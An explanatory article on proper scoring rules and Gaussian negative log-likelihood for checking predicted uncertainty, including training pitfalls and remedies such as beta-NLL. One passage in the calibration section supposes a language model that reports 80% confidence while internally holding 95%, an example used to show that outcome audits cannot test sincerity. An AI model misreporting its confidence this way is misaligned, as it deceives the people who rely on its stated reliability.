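# Proper scoring rules for predictions with varying uncertainty, and their use in checking a model's self-reported confidence

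## What is needed to check a stated uncertainty

A scoring rule is a function that scores a probabilistic prediction once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating probabilities other than the ones they believe. Meteorologists developed the first such rules around 1950 to score weather forecasts, and economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers later adopted them. A newer use is to check what AI systems report about their own reliability, such as the error bar a neural network attaches to a measurement or the confidence a language model states with an answer.

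For example, a forecasting model might give tomorrow's noon temperature as "12 degrees, give or take 2", and a language model might answer a history question and add, "I am 80% sure this answer is right."

The temperature statement becomes a forecast once someone specifies what "give or take 2" means. On a common reading, it describes a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives about a 68% probability of a reading between 10 and 14 and about 95% of one between 8 and 16. The statement about the history answer is also a forecast, though an unusual one, because it predicts the answer's grade. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses a variable that equals 1 if a model's answer is correct and 0 if not, and defines confidence as the probability that this variable equals 1. Under this definition,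 "I am 80% sure" gives the probability of a yes-or-no event, as "80% chance of rain" does.

A single outcome cannot refute either statement. Suppose the thermometer reads 17, which is two and a half standard deviations from the mean. Under the forecast, a miss at least that large has a probability of about 1.2%, so a flawless forecaster who issued such a statement every day would miss by that much on four or five days each year. The wrong history answer is even less informative, since answers given with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. One case can refute only a claim of 0% or 100%, so checking any other probability requires a record of many cases.

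### Spread, and where it comes from

A predictive distribution is the probabilities a forecaster assigns to all the possible outcomes, given an input such as a pressure map or the text of a question. Its variance is the expected squared distance between the outcome and the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If "give or take 2" is read as a standard deviation, as above, the variance is 4.

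Predictions are homoscedastic if the forecaster attaches the same spread to every case, and heteroscedastic (also spelled "heteroskedastic") if the spread changes with the input. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) also applies the word to data in which the variance of the noise depends on the input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the example of a network that estimates distances from a photograph. The network should be confident about a textured scene with strong perspective lines and very unsure about a picture of a blank wall, so the same error bar for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

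A yes-or-no forecast has no separate spread to state, because its probability determines its variance. An event with probability p, coded 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), so a forecast of 80% implies a variance of 0.16 and a forecast of 50% implies 0.25. A language model that reports one confidence per answer therefore makes heteroscedastic predictions whenever those confidences imply different variances.

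Much of the machine-learning literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. More data of the same kind should reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that statisticians long treated uncertainty as nearly synonymous with probability. They link the newer interest in separating the two kinds to practical concerns such as safety requirements.

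Kendall and Gal calculate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They run a network several times on the same input, each time with a different random subset of its weights switched off, and each run produces a mean and a variance. The total predictive variance is the variance of the means across runs (the epistemic part) plus the average of the variances (the aleatoric part). Suppose one run gives 11 degrees and another 13, each with a variance of 3. The means have a variance of 1 and the average variance is 3, so the total is 4 and the prediction is 12 degrees, give or take 2. If both runs instead give 12 with a variance of 4, the stated prediction is the same, but the runs agree and all the variance is aleatoric.

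The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not very firm. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both together, describes epistemic uncertainty as gone once one knows the exact distribution of the outcome given the input, even if several outcomes remain possible. But measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce the remaining, aleatoric part as well, because it changes what "given the input" covers. A coin toss is the standard case of pure chance, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it with better than even odds. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) finds that researchers use "epistemic" for several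 different mathematical quantities, and that many papers conflate a model's own uncertainty with the scatter in the data and with the model's accuracy. The terms remain usable if whoever uses them says which inputs count as available and what would count as more data.

### Scoring rules and propriety

Write P for the distribution that the forecaster states and y for the outcome. A scoring rule S assigns a number S(P, y) to the pair. Here that number is always a loss, so lower is better. If the outcome Y follows some distribution Q, write S(P, Q) for the expected loss of stating P, that is, the average of S(P, Y) over outcomes drawn from Q. The rule is proper if

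S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

within the class of distributions under consideration, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. This is the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, adopt in their review. In words: under a proper rule nothing beats stating Q, and under a strictly proper rule nothing else even ties with it.

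The word "strictly" matters for statements like the one about temperature. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the stated mean and the outcome. The expected loss is then the squared gap between the stated and true means, plus the true variance. Stating the true distribution minimises this, so the rule is proper, but any other distribution with the same mean also minimises it, so the rule is not strictly proper. "12, give or take 2" and "12, give or take 20" get the same loss every day, so an auditor who looks only at mean squared error has not checked the error bar.

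Q can stand for the forecaster's belief or for the distribution that generates the outcomes. If Q is the belief, the inequality concerns incentives, because the forecaster expects to gain nothing by stating a different distribution. If Q is the generating distribution, the inequality concerns accuracy, and a forecaster who states Q will in the long run score at least as well as any rival. The mathematics is the same, so the two readings are easy to confuse.

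### One coin, two scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that a bent coin will land heads with probability 0.7, and must state a probability p. Code heads as 1 and tails as 0. One natural loss is the absolute error, the plain distance between p and the outcome. Its expected value is

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

which falls all the way to p = 1. Squared error behaves differently. Its expected value is

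0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest at p = 0.7 and nowhere else.

| Stated probability of heads | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (the belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster who claims certainty has a lower expected loss than the one who reports the belief (0.30 versus 0.42). Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* shows that the best statement is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. At exactly one half, every statement has the same expected loss. Forecasters call any departure from one's belief "hedging", so exaggeration counts as hedging too, contrary to everyday usage. In the history example, a language model that is right 80% of the time would average an absolute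 error of 0.32 by saying 80% and only 0.20 by saying 100%, so an auditor who ranked models by absolute error would favor those that overstate their confidence.

The squared-error formula has two parts. The term (p − 0.7)² is the penalty for stating p instead of 0.7. The remaining 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the variance of the toss, and is the same whatever p is stated. Every proper score splits this way, into an amount that depends only on Q, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the entropy, and a non-negative penalty for the gap between P and Q. Whether a loss of 0.21 is bad or the best possible therefore depends on the coin.

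Squared error for probabilities is now known as the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by studying the scoring when they should have been studying the weather. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double the modern ones, and his 0.42 corresponds to the coin's 0.21.

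I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The standard synthesis is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. It characterises proper rules for outcomes of almost any type. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so their inequalities are reversed from those used here.

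### Three things "honest" can mean

Early work on scoring rules focused on human experts. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) describes the scores of the 1960s and 1970s as, in effect, a system of rewards for getting people to express their judgments as probabilities. The claim that such a system makes forecasters honest is ambiguous, because people use "honest uncertainty" for at least three different properties.

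One property to check is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% sure turn out right. An auditor can test this by counting outcomes.

Another property to check is whether the stated uncertainty agrees with the speaker's belief, so that the speaker says 80% because they think 80%. Outcomes alone cannot show this. Suppose a model's internal state corresponds to 95% confidence, but it has learned to report 80% on questions where it is right 80% of the time. Its record looks the same as that of a sincere, well-informed speaker. A proper score gives a forecaster that tries to get a good score a reason to be sincere, but it does not test sincerity. To do that, the auditor needs evidence of the belief that does not depend on the statement being audited. A sincere statement can also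 be inaccurate. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an action can be optimal under someone's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality badly.

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) called the match between weather forecasts and the forecaster's judgment "consistency" and the match between forecasts and observations "quality". He distinguished both from a forecast's value to the people who use it.

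In the remaining sense, stating uncertainty means disclosing ignorance. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both say 50% for heads. Both statements may be calibrated and sincere, and they incur the same loss whichever way the coin lands. The difference shows only when new evidence arrives, such as twenty heads in a row, which should change the second person's forecast a lot and the first person's hardly at all. An evaluator can therefore check for ignorance by supplying information and seeing whether the forecast changes, or by asking for a statement richer than a single probability, though that has its own difficulties.

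### What the auditor has to have in hand

An audit against outcomes needs a defined event, a recorded statement, an outcome that someone grades independently, and many cases.

The event can be hard to define. For the temperature, we have to specify the station and the hour, and whether "give or take 2" means one standard deviation or a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. For the history answer, we have to decide what counts as right. Mucsányi and colleagues show a photograph of a cluttered desk from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The official label is "desk", but the picture also shows a monitor and a coffee mug, which are both categories in the collection. A model that answers "monitor" with 90% confidence is marked wrong, though the model may not be at fault.

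The stated uncertainty has to be recorded before the outcome is known, exactly as the system gave it, and the record has to include the cases that went badly. If the auditor turns "fairly sure" into 75% afterwards, the result depends partly on the auditor's interpretation.

Independent grading means that neither the system nor its stated confidence influences the grade. Even random errors in the answer key distort the check. If a model is right 80% of the time and the key reverses 5% of the grades, the model will appear to be right 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), and its accurate stated confidence of 80% will look too high.

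If a model's 80% confidence is accurate, 100 independent answers at that confidence will yield about 80 right answers, with a standard deviation of 4. That is enough to expose a model that is right only half the time, but not to tell 80% accuracy from 75%. With 1,600 answers, the standard deviation of the observed share falls to one percentage point, which makes the difference clear. Independence matters because ten rewordings of one question are closer to one case than to ten. An auditor comparing two forecasters should also average their scores over the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery warn that some places and seasons are easier to predict than others, so a lower loss on a different set of days may reflect only easier weather.

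Counting works for the language model because it outputs "80%" many times. Heteroscedastic temperature forecasts, such as 12 give or take 2 today and 9.5 give or take 3.1 tomorrow, may never repeat, which leaves no identical forecasts to count. A scoring rule avoids this problem because it gives each forecast its own loss, and the auditor averages the losses. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem that justifies this step. If a rule is strictly proper, only a forecaster who states the correct distribution at essentially every input achieves the lowest expected loss over inputs and outcomes together. Given enough cases, a forecaster who says "give or take 2" in both calm and stormy weather will have a higher average loss than one who states the right spread for each.

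## Scoring a predicted mean and spread with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood

Most machine-learning papers score a forecast of a mean and a standard deviation with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or Gaussian NLL. It is Good's logarithmic score applied to the normal density.

Write m for the stated mean, s for the stated standard deviation and y for the outcome. The normal density at y is

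(1/√(2πs²)) · exp(−(y − m)²/(2s²)),

and minus its natural logarithm is

L = ½ ln(2π) + ½ ln s² + (y − m)²/(2s²).

The score is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Many papers drop the constant ½ ln(2π), about 0.919, which is the same for every forecast.

The term (y − m)²/(2s²) measures the squared error relative to the stated variance, so a forecaster can shrink it by stating a larger s. The term ½ ln s² discourages this because it increases with s regardless of the outcome. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) points out that without this second term, a model could reach a loss of zero by predicting infinite uncertainty for every outcome.

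If a forecast gives a mean of 12 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the temperature turns out to be 13, the loss is 0.919 + 0.693 + 0.125 = 1.737. If the temperature is 17, the loss is 4.737. With a standard deviation of 5, the losses would be 2.548 and 3.028. The wider forecast's loss is 0.81 nats higher at 13 degrees and 1.71 nats lower at 17, so which forecast has the lower average loss depends on how often large errors occur.

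The value of the loss means little by itself, so an auditor can learn from it only by comparing two forecasters on the same cases and in the same units. The loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1. For example, a forecast with s = 0.01 that hits the outcome exactly gets −3.69. The loss also depends on the units. Recording the temperatures in Fahrenheit adds ln 1.8, or 0.588, to every loss.

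### The spread with the lowest expected loss

Suppose the outcomes have true mean μ and true variance σ², and the stated mean is off by b = m − μ. The squared miss then averages σ² + b², the noise plus the squared bias, and the expected loss is

½ ln(2π) + ½ ln s² + (σ² + b²)/(2s²).

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives the same expression, doubled and without the constant. Its slope with respect to s² is

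1/(2s²) − (σ² + b²)/(2s⁴),

which is negative for small s², positive for large s², and zero at

s² = σ² + b².

The best spread to state covers the predictor's own error as well as the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the forecaster's mean is 1.5 degrees too high, the best spread is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5 degrees. A spread of 2 degrees would correctly describe the variation in the weather, but it would understate how far the forecast tends to be from the actual temperature.

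This doesn't conflict with propriety. Compared with stating the true distribution, the biased forecaster loses 0.281 nats a day by saying "give or take 2" and 0.223 by saying "give or take 2.5". Widening the spread removes only a small part of the loss, while correcting the mean would remove all of it. But forecasters who knew their bias would already have corrected it. In practice the bias also varies from case to case, and b² is the average of its square over cases that the forecaster cannot distinguish.

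A variance fitted with this loss therefore mixes the aleatoric part, or noise, with some of the epistemic part. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, used this to recover the noise by subtraction. They trained one model to reconstruct clean images of handwritten digits, and another on the same images with noise added in a rectangular patch whose angle depended on the digit. When they subtracted the first model's variances from the second's, the patch appeared at the right angle for each digit. But this method requires both clean and noisy measurements of the same things, so an auditor who has one model and one stated variance per case cannot separate σ² from b².

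### What a wrong spread costs

Now let the mean be correct, so that b = 0. Subtracting the lowest possible expected loss from the expected loss at s leaves the excess

½[σ²/s² − 1 − ln(σ²/s²)].

*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) gives the score's divergence as twice this quantity plus a term for bias. The excess depends only on the ratio of the stated spread to the true spread.

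| Error in the stated standard deviation | Excess loss if too wide (nats) | Excess loss if too narrow (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| factor of 1.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0097 |
| factor of 1.5 | 0.128 | 0.220 |
| factor of 2 | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| factor of 3 | 0.654 | 2.90 |
| factor of 10 | 1.81 | 47.2 |

A spread that is slightly too wide adds nearly the same loss as one that is too narrow by the same factor. When the factor is large, the narrow spread adds far more, because its loss grows with the square of the factor, while the loss from a wide spread grows with the logarithm. Harakeh and Waslander show this asymmetry with DETR, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph. They gave all the boxes the same variance and then varied it over seven orders of magnitude. The variance that gave the lowest loss was about a hundred times smaller for accurate boxes than for inaccurate ones.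 In both groups, the loss rose much more steeply when the variance was too small than when it was too large.

A forecaster who is unsure of the spread should therefore lean towards a wider one. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a true spread of 1 degree, and half are stormy, with a spread of 3. A forecaster who can't tell them apart does best by stating a spread of √5, or about 2.24, every day. This is the square root of the average variance, and it is larger than the average spread of 2. A forecaster who can tell them apart and gives a heteroscedastic forecast, stating 1 on calm days and 3 on stormy ones, scores better by 0.255 nats a day on average.

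On a single day, a forecaster who states the wrong spread can get a lower loss by luck. If the true spread is 2 degrees and the mean is right, a forecaster who says "give or take 4" gets a lower loss than one who says "give or take 2" on about 17% of days, when the reading misses the mean by more than 2.7 degrees. Over 100 independent days, the average gap of 0.318 nats is about six times its standard error, so an auditor would find it easily. If the stated spread is only 10% too wide, the average gap is much smaller, and an auditor would need about 830 days for it to reach twice its standard error.

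### When the truth is not normal

The formula for the loss comes from the normal distribution, but the expected loss depends on the outcomes only through their mean and variance. Stating the true mean and variance therefore gives the lowest expected loss for any distribution with a finite variance.

Statisticians know the loss in this wider role as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, after a 1999 paper by those two authors:

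ln s² + (y − m)²/s².

This is twice the Gaussian NLL without the constant, so the two rank forecasters identically. Waghmare and Ziegel include it among the scores that depend on a distribution only through a summary, here its mean and variance. They also note that the variance alone is not elicitable, meaning that no loss always makes the true variance the best single number to state. An auditor can check a stated mean and variance together but has no comparable score for an error bar without a central estimate.

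Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, states that the score is proper for all distributions with finite variance, but strictly proper only within a class whose members are determined by their mean and variance. The normal distributions are one such class. The score is not strictly proper over all finite-variance distributions, because different distributions can have the same mean and variance.

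The score cannot distinguish between distributions that have the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose one forecaster believes tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 12 degrees and standard deviation 2, while another believes it will be 10 degrees plus an exponentially distributed amount that averages 2 degrees. The second distribution also has mean 12 and standard deviation 2, but it never falls below 10 and has a long tail on the warm side. The probability of a reading above 18 is 0.13% under the normal distribution and 1.8% under the exponential one. Both forecasters report "12, give or take 2", so they get the same loss, whichever of them is right.

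If both forecasters instead published their full densities, the logarithmic score would distinguish them. If the exponential version were true, the forecaster who published it would score better by an average of 0.42 nats a day. So a good Gaussian NLL is evidence for the stated mean and spread, but not for a tail probability computed from them by assuming a bell curve.

The finite-variance requirement excludes some heavy-tailed distributions, for which the expected loss is infinite for every s and the average loss over a growing record never converges. Even with a finite variance, a single outcome ten stated standard deviations from the mean adds 50 nats, as much as the typical excess from 157 cases with a spread twice too wide. The CRPS, which the next section compares with the NLL, grows only in proportion to the size of such a miss.

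### Training a network on the loss

Machine-learning researchers use the Gaussian NLL more often to train models than to score existing forecasts. In 1994, Nix and Weigend proposed training a neural network to output both a mean m(x) and a variance s²(x) for each input x by minimizing the average Gaussian NLL over the training data. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and much later work on uncertainty in regression, including Kendall and Gal's, builds on it.

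Training proceeds by gradient descent. A program computes the slope of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, changes the weights so as to move a small step downhill, and repeats this many thousands of times. The slopes are

∂L/∂m = (m − y)/s²,

∂L/∂s² = (s² − (y − m)²)/(2s⁴).

Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean m is proportional to m − y, so the largest errors affect training most. The NLL divides this gradient by the predicted variance. Suppose a network's error is 0.1 in one region and 1 in another, and its predicted spread matches the error in each. Under squared error, a point with the larger error has ten times the gradient of a point with the smaller one (1 against 0.1), but under the NLL it has a tenth of the gradient (1 against 10).

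This weighting is sensible if the badly fitted region really is noisy, because a miss of 1 is then weak evidence about where the mean should be. But the region may be free of noise and merely hard to learn. The network can then lower its loss quickly by raising the variance there, which leaves only a small gradient for improving the mean.

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) produced this failure on a very easy problem, learning the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) from points with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian NLL still had large parts of the curve wrong after 10 million. Seitzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random starting points and optimisers, and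 no optimiser brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

Seitzer and colleagues also traced how the failure develops. The network first finds roughly the best straight line through the data and sets its variance to match the remaining errors. Errors above and below the line balance, so the mean barely changes. Then one end of the curve begins to fit, the variance there shrinks, and that end contributes a growing share of the gradient. They show that this amounts to squared-error training on a data set where each point is sampled with probability proportional to 1/s². In the part of the curve that the network never fitted, the probability of drawing a given point fell to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under even sampling.

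Seitzer and colleagues also found this effect beyond toy curves, in a network trained on the NLL to predict how an object will slide when an agent acts on it. The network fitted the easy cases very closely and predicted high uncertainty for a long tail of hard ones. The researchers found that these hard cases were the most important to get right, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

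Stirn and colleagues used ordinary NLL training to fit a network to 500 points from a wavy curve. Nearly all the points came from the middle of the range, with one isolated point on either side. The network fitted the middle but missed the isolated point on the right by a wide margin, and it predicted a correspondingly large variance there.

### Why the same loss can grade well and train badly

All of this is consistent with the derivation above, because propriety determines only where the expected loss is lowest, while gradient descent depends on the slope of the loss along the way there.

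Suppose the network always states the best spread for its current error, s² = σ² + b². Its expected loss is then ½ ln(σ² + b²) plus a constant, with slope

b/(σ² + b²)

in the direction of b. The slope is steepest at b = σ, and beyond that point it gets flatter as the error grows. With the sine curve's noise of 0.01, the slope is 50 at an error of 0.01, about 10 at an error of 0.1 and only 2.5 at an error of 0.4. Squared error has the opposite property, since its slope keeps growing with the error. Both losses have their minimum at b = 0, but one of them is nearly flat, relative to the rest of the data, exactly where the network is most wrong.

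The slope of the loss doesn't affect a finished network's score. A straight line through the sine curve at about zero has a typical error of 0.28. Even with the best possible spread for that error, its loss is about 3.3 nats per case worse than the correct fit's. The bad network is therefore easy to detect by its NLL, even though training on the NLL produced it.

Propriety means that no possible prediction has a better expected score than the true one, but a network with limited capacity can express only some predictions and must often give up accuracy in one region to gain it in another. Squared error and the NLL weight errors in those regions differently, so they can favour different networks even though the true mean minimises both.

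A different problem arises when a network is flexible enough for its predicted mean to pass exactly through every training outcome. The squared misses are then all zero, and the loss falls without limit as the predicted spread shrinks. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) describes maximum likelihood as ill-posed in this setting and studies how the fit changes with the strength of regularisation, the training penalty on overly complicated functions. The loss lacks a minimum only on the training cases. On new outcomes, a network that predicts near-zero spreads will have misses many times larger than those spreads, and its loss will be huge. An auditor should therefore compute the NLL only on cases not used in training.

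### Changing the gradients

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, called β-NLL, multiplies the loss of each case by s^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1. The program treats this factor as a constant when it computes slopes. The slope for the mean becomes

(m − y)/s^(2−2β).

At β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and at β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. The factor is positive and contributes no gradient of its own, so the average gradient is still zero at the true mean and variance. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. The table shows some of their results on held-out data. "Energy" and "yacht" are two of the twelve small public data sets they used from the UCI repository.

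| Task and measure (lower is better) | Trained on NLL | Trained on β-NLL, β = 0.5 | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object, root mean squared error | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm moving an object, root mean squared error | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |
| Robot arm moving an object, average NLL | −18.7 | −24.7 | – |
| Energy, root mean squared error | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
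| Yacht, root mean squared error | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |

On the robot-arm task, the network trained on the NLL had a worse NLL than the one trained on β-NLL, a modified version of it. The comparison is noisy because the NLL-trained network's score varied by about 7 nats between five training runs. The other network's score varied by less than 0.1, and this consistency is itself an argument for β-NLL. However, β-NLL did not help on the yacht data, which have only 308 cases. Training on squared error gave the most accurate mean, or was statistically tied with the best method, on all twelve UCI data sets, so β-NLL reduces the harm that NLL training does to the mean's accuracy but doesn't remove it.

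Seitzer and colleagues warn that β-NLL is for training and not for evaluation. With β = 1 and the constant dropped, the value of the loss is ½ s² ln s² + ½(y − m)². The squared error is no longer divided by the stated variance, so the value is lowest at s² = 1/e, about 0.37, regardless of the true variance. An auditor who graded forecasters this way would reward all of them for stating the same variance.

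Stirn and colleagues set a stricter standard for networks that output both a mean and a variance. They call such a network "faithful" if its means are at least as accurate, on average, as those of a baseline trained on squared error, which is the same network without the parts that serve only the variance. (This sense differs from faithfulness between a stated confidence and a model's internal uncertainty.) They make the network faithful by changing the gradients in two ways. The first change multiplies the gradient for the mean by the variance, which cancels the division by the variance in the original gradient. The second stops the variance output from changing the layers it shares with the mean output. Every update to the mean is then identical to the baseline's, so they can prove that the network is faithful.

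Faithful training was tested on 11 UCI data sets, with outcomes rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. On the yacht data, the typical error of the predicted mean was 0.657 under ordinary NLL training and 0.023 under faithful training. On the naval data, the figures were 0.533 and 0.025. Faithful training had the best or tied-best predicted mean on all 11 data sets, ordinary NLL training on one, and β-NLL with β = 0.5 on seven.

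Stirn and colleagues also count faithful training as best or tied for likelihood on all 11 datasets, but they excluded every model whose means were significantly worse than the baseline's and judged ties by comparing whole distributions of scores. Ordinary training had a better average NLL than faithful training on four of the 11. On the Boston housing data, for example, its average loss was 2.04, against 17.4 for faithful training. The largest average loss was 97,600 nats, for β-NLL with β = 1 on the carbon data, even though its means were nearly as good as the baseline's. A few cases with tiny stated spreads can produce an average that large, so an auditor has reason to look at the individual losses before trusting an average.

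The guarantee also prevents a faithful network from predicting the mean better than its baseline, which networks trained with β-NLL occasionally do.

### Changing what the network outputs

In 2023 Immer, Palumbo and colleagues argued in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* that protecting the mean in this way can leave the variance poorly trained. Their test case uses images of handwritten digits, each rotated by a random angle that the network has to predict. The noise in the recorded angle depends on the digit, with a standard deviation that rises from 1 degree for a zero to 100 degrees for a nine. The network therefore has to recognise the digit to predict the variance, but not to predict the mean.

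After training, a simple linear classifier was used to predict the digit from the network's last layer. Its accuracy was 52.2% for a network that had never learned a variance. It was 51.3% with faithful training, so the shared layers held no extra information about the digit. Accuracy rose to 71.6% with β-NLL at β = 0.5 and 76.8% with the method of Immer and colleagues.

Their method changes the outputs. In place of the mean and variance, the network produces the "natural parameters" of the normal distribution,

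η₁ = m/s² and η₂ = −1/(2s²),

from which anyone can recover m and s². The statement and its grade are unchanged, but the slopes are different. With respect to η₁ the slope of the loss is simply m − y, with no division by the variance. The loss is also convex in η₁ and η₂ together, meaning that it has no false valleys in those two numbers, which is not true of the mean and variance. It can still have them in the weights of the network. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) had already used the same outputs in a neural network for causal discovery. Immer and colleagues added an approximate Bayesian method that sets the strength of regularisation automatically, and the 76.8% is the result of the whole package.

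*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics paper, compares squared error, the ordinary Gaussian NLL and the natural-parameter version on data without noise. The ordinary NLL gave the most accurate predictions, followed by squared error and then the natural-parameter version. The paper suggests that natural parameters may help only when the noise varies across the training set. NLL training improved the mean here, so the failure on the sine curve isn't inevitable.

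Other researchers have replaced the normal distribution or the scoring rule. *Variational Variance* (2020) treats the variance as uncertain, which gives the predictive distribution heavier tails. In comparisons by Seitzer and colleagues, methods of this kind generally had better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate means, and one of them roughly doubled the training time. Harakeh and Waslander found that object detectors trained on the NLL predicted wide spreads whether or not their boxes were correct. Training on the energy score, a multivariate version of the CRPS, gave narrower and better calibrated spreads.

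By 2026, no remedy had become standard. *Halo* (2026), a forecasting paper, adopts β-NLL for its stability. *CAAL* (2026), which deals with atmospheric data, uses β-NLL, faithful regression and the method of Immer and colleagues as baselines. It keeps the architecture and optimiser the same for all of them, so differences in results come from the training objective. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) examines data in which some outcome values are rare and uses the slopes of the NLL to analyse what it calls "optimization laziness".

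*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* observes that most of the remedies add settings to tune and often make the mean less accurate. It proposes training the network only to predict the mean, then estimating the variance from the network's internal representations. Estimating the variance this way can't make the mean less accurate, but the variance estimate itself could be poor. In the rotated digits example, the variance depends on the digit, and a network trained only to predict the angle may keep too little information about the digit.

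## Choosing a score when some cases are noisier than others

All proper scores, including the Gaussian NLL, give the true distribution the lowest expected loss. But *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2013 finding by Merkle and Steyvers that the same is true of models that assign probabilities to categories. Nearly every forecast an auditor meets is imperfect, so the choice of score affects which errors count most and, when some cases are noisier than others, which cases count most.

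### The CRPS

The main alternative to the logarithmic score for numerical outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the stated probability that the outcome is at most x. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A temperature forecast implies a yes-or-no forecast at every threshold, such as "the reading will be at most 14 degrees". The expression inside the integral is the Brier score of that yes-or-no forecast, and the integral adds these scores up over all thresholds.

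The same quantity has a second form,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the stated distribution. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. On its own it would be lowest for a forecaster who named a single value, so the second term gives back half the average distance between two draws. This form needs only a set of draws and no formula for the density. That suits weather services, which forecast by running a simulation several times from slightly different starting conditions.

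The forecast "12 degrees, give or take 2" has a CRPS of 0.66 if the reading is 13 and 3.88 if it is 17. The forecast "12, give or take 5" has a CRPS of 1.25 and 3.01 for the same readings. The CRPS has the units of the outcome, here degrees. For a forecast of a single value, it reduces to the absolute error, so an auditor can use it to compare a system that states error bars with one that doesn't.

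The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery recount a dispute about whether it should. Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability placed very close to the true value. Atmospheric scientists also wanted to give some credit for probability that was a little farther from the outcome, as the CRPS does. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) illustrates the difference with two forecasters who give the observed value the same probability and so get the same logarithmic score, but one of them has a worse CRPS.

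Forecasters can also game the logarithmic score when it is applied to densities. If a thermometer reports whole degrees, a forecaster can put a tall, thin spike of density on each whole number and score very well without knowing much about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 prediction contest. The CRPS avoids it because thin spikes barely change the cumulative distribution F.

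### Too wide or too narrow

Suppose the outcome is normal with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster states the right mean and a standard deviation s. The difference between a draw X and the outcome is then normal with variance s² + σ², and the difference between two draws has variance 2s². A normal variable with mean zero and variance v has an average absolute value of √(2v/π), so the expected CRPS is

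√(2(s² + σ²)/π) − s/√π.

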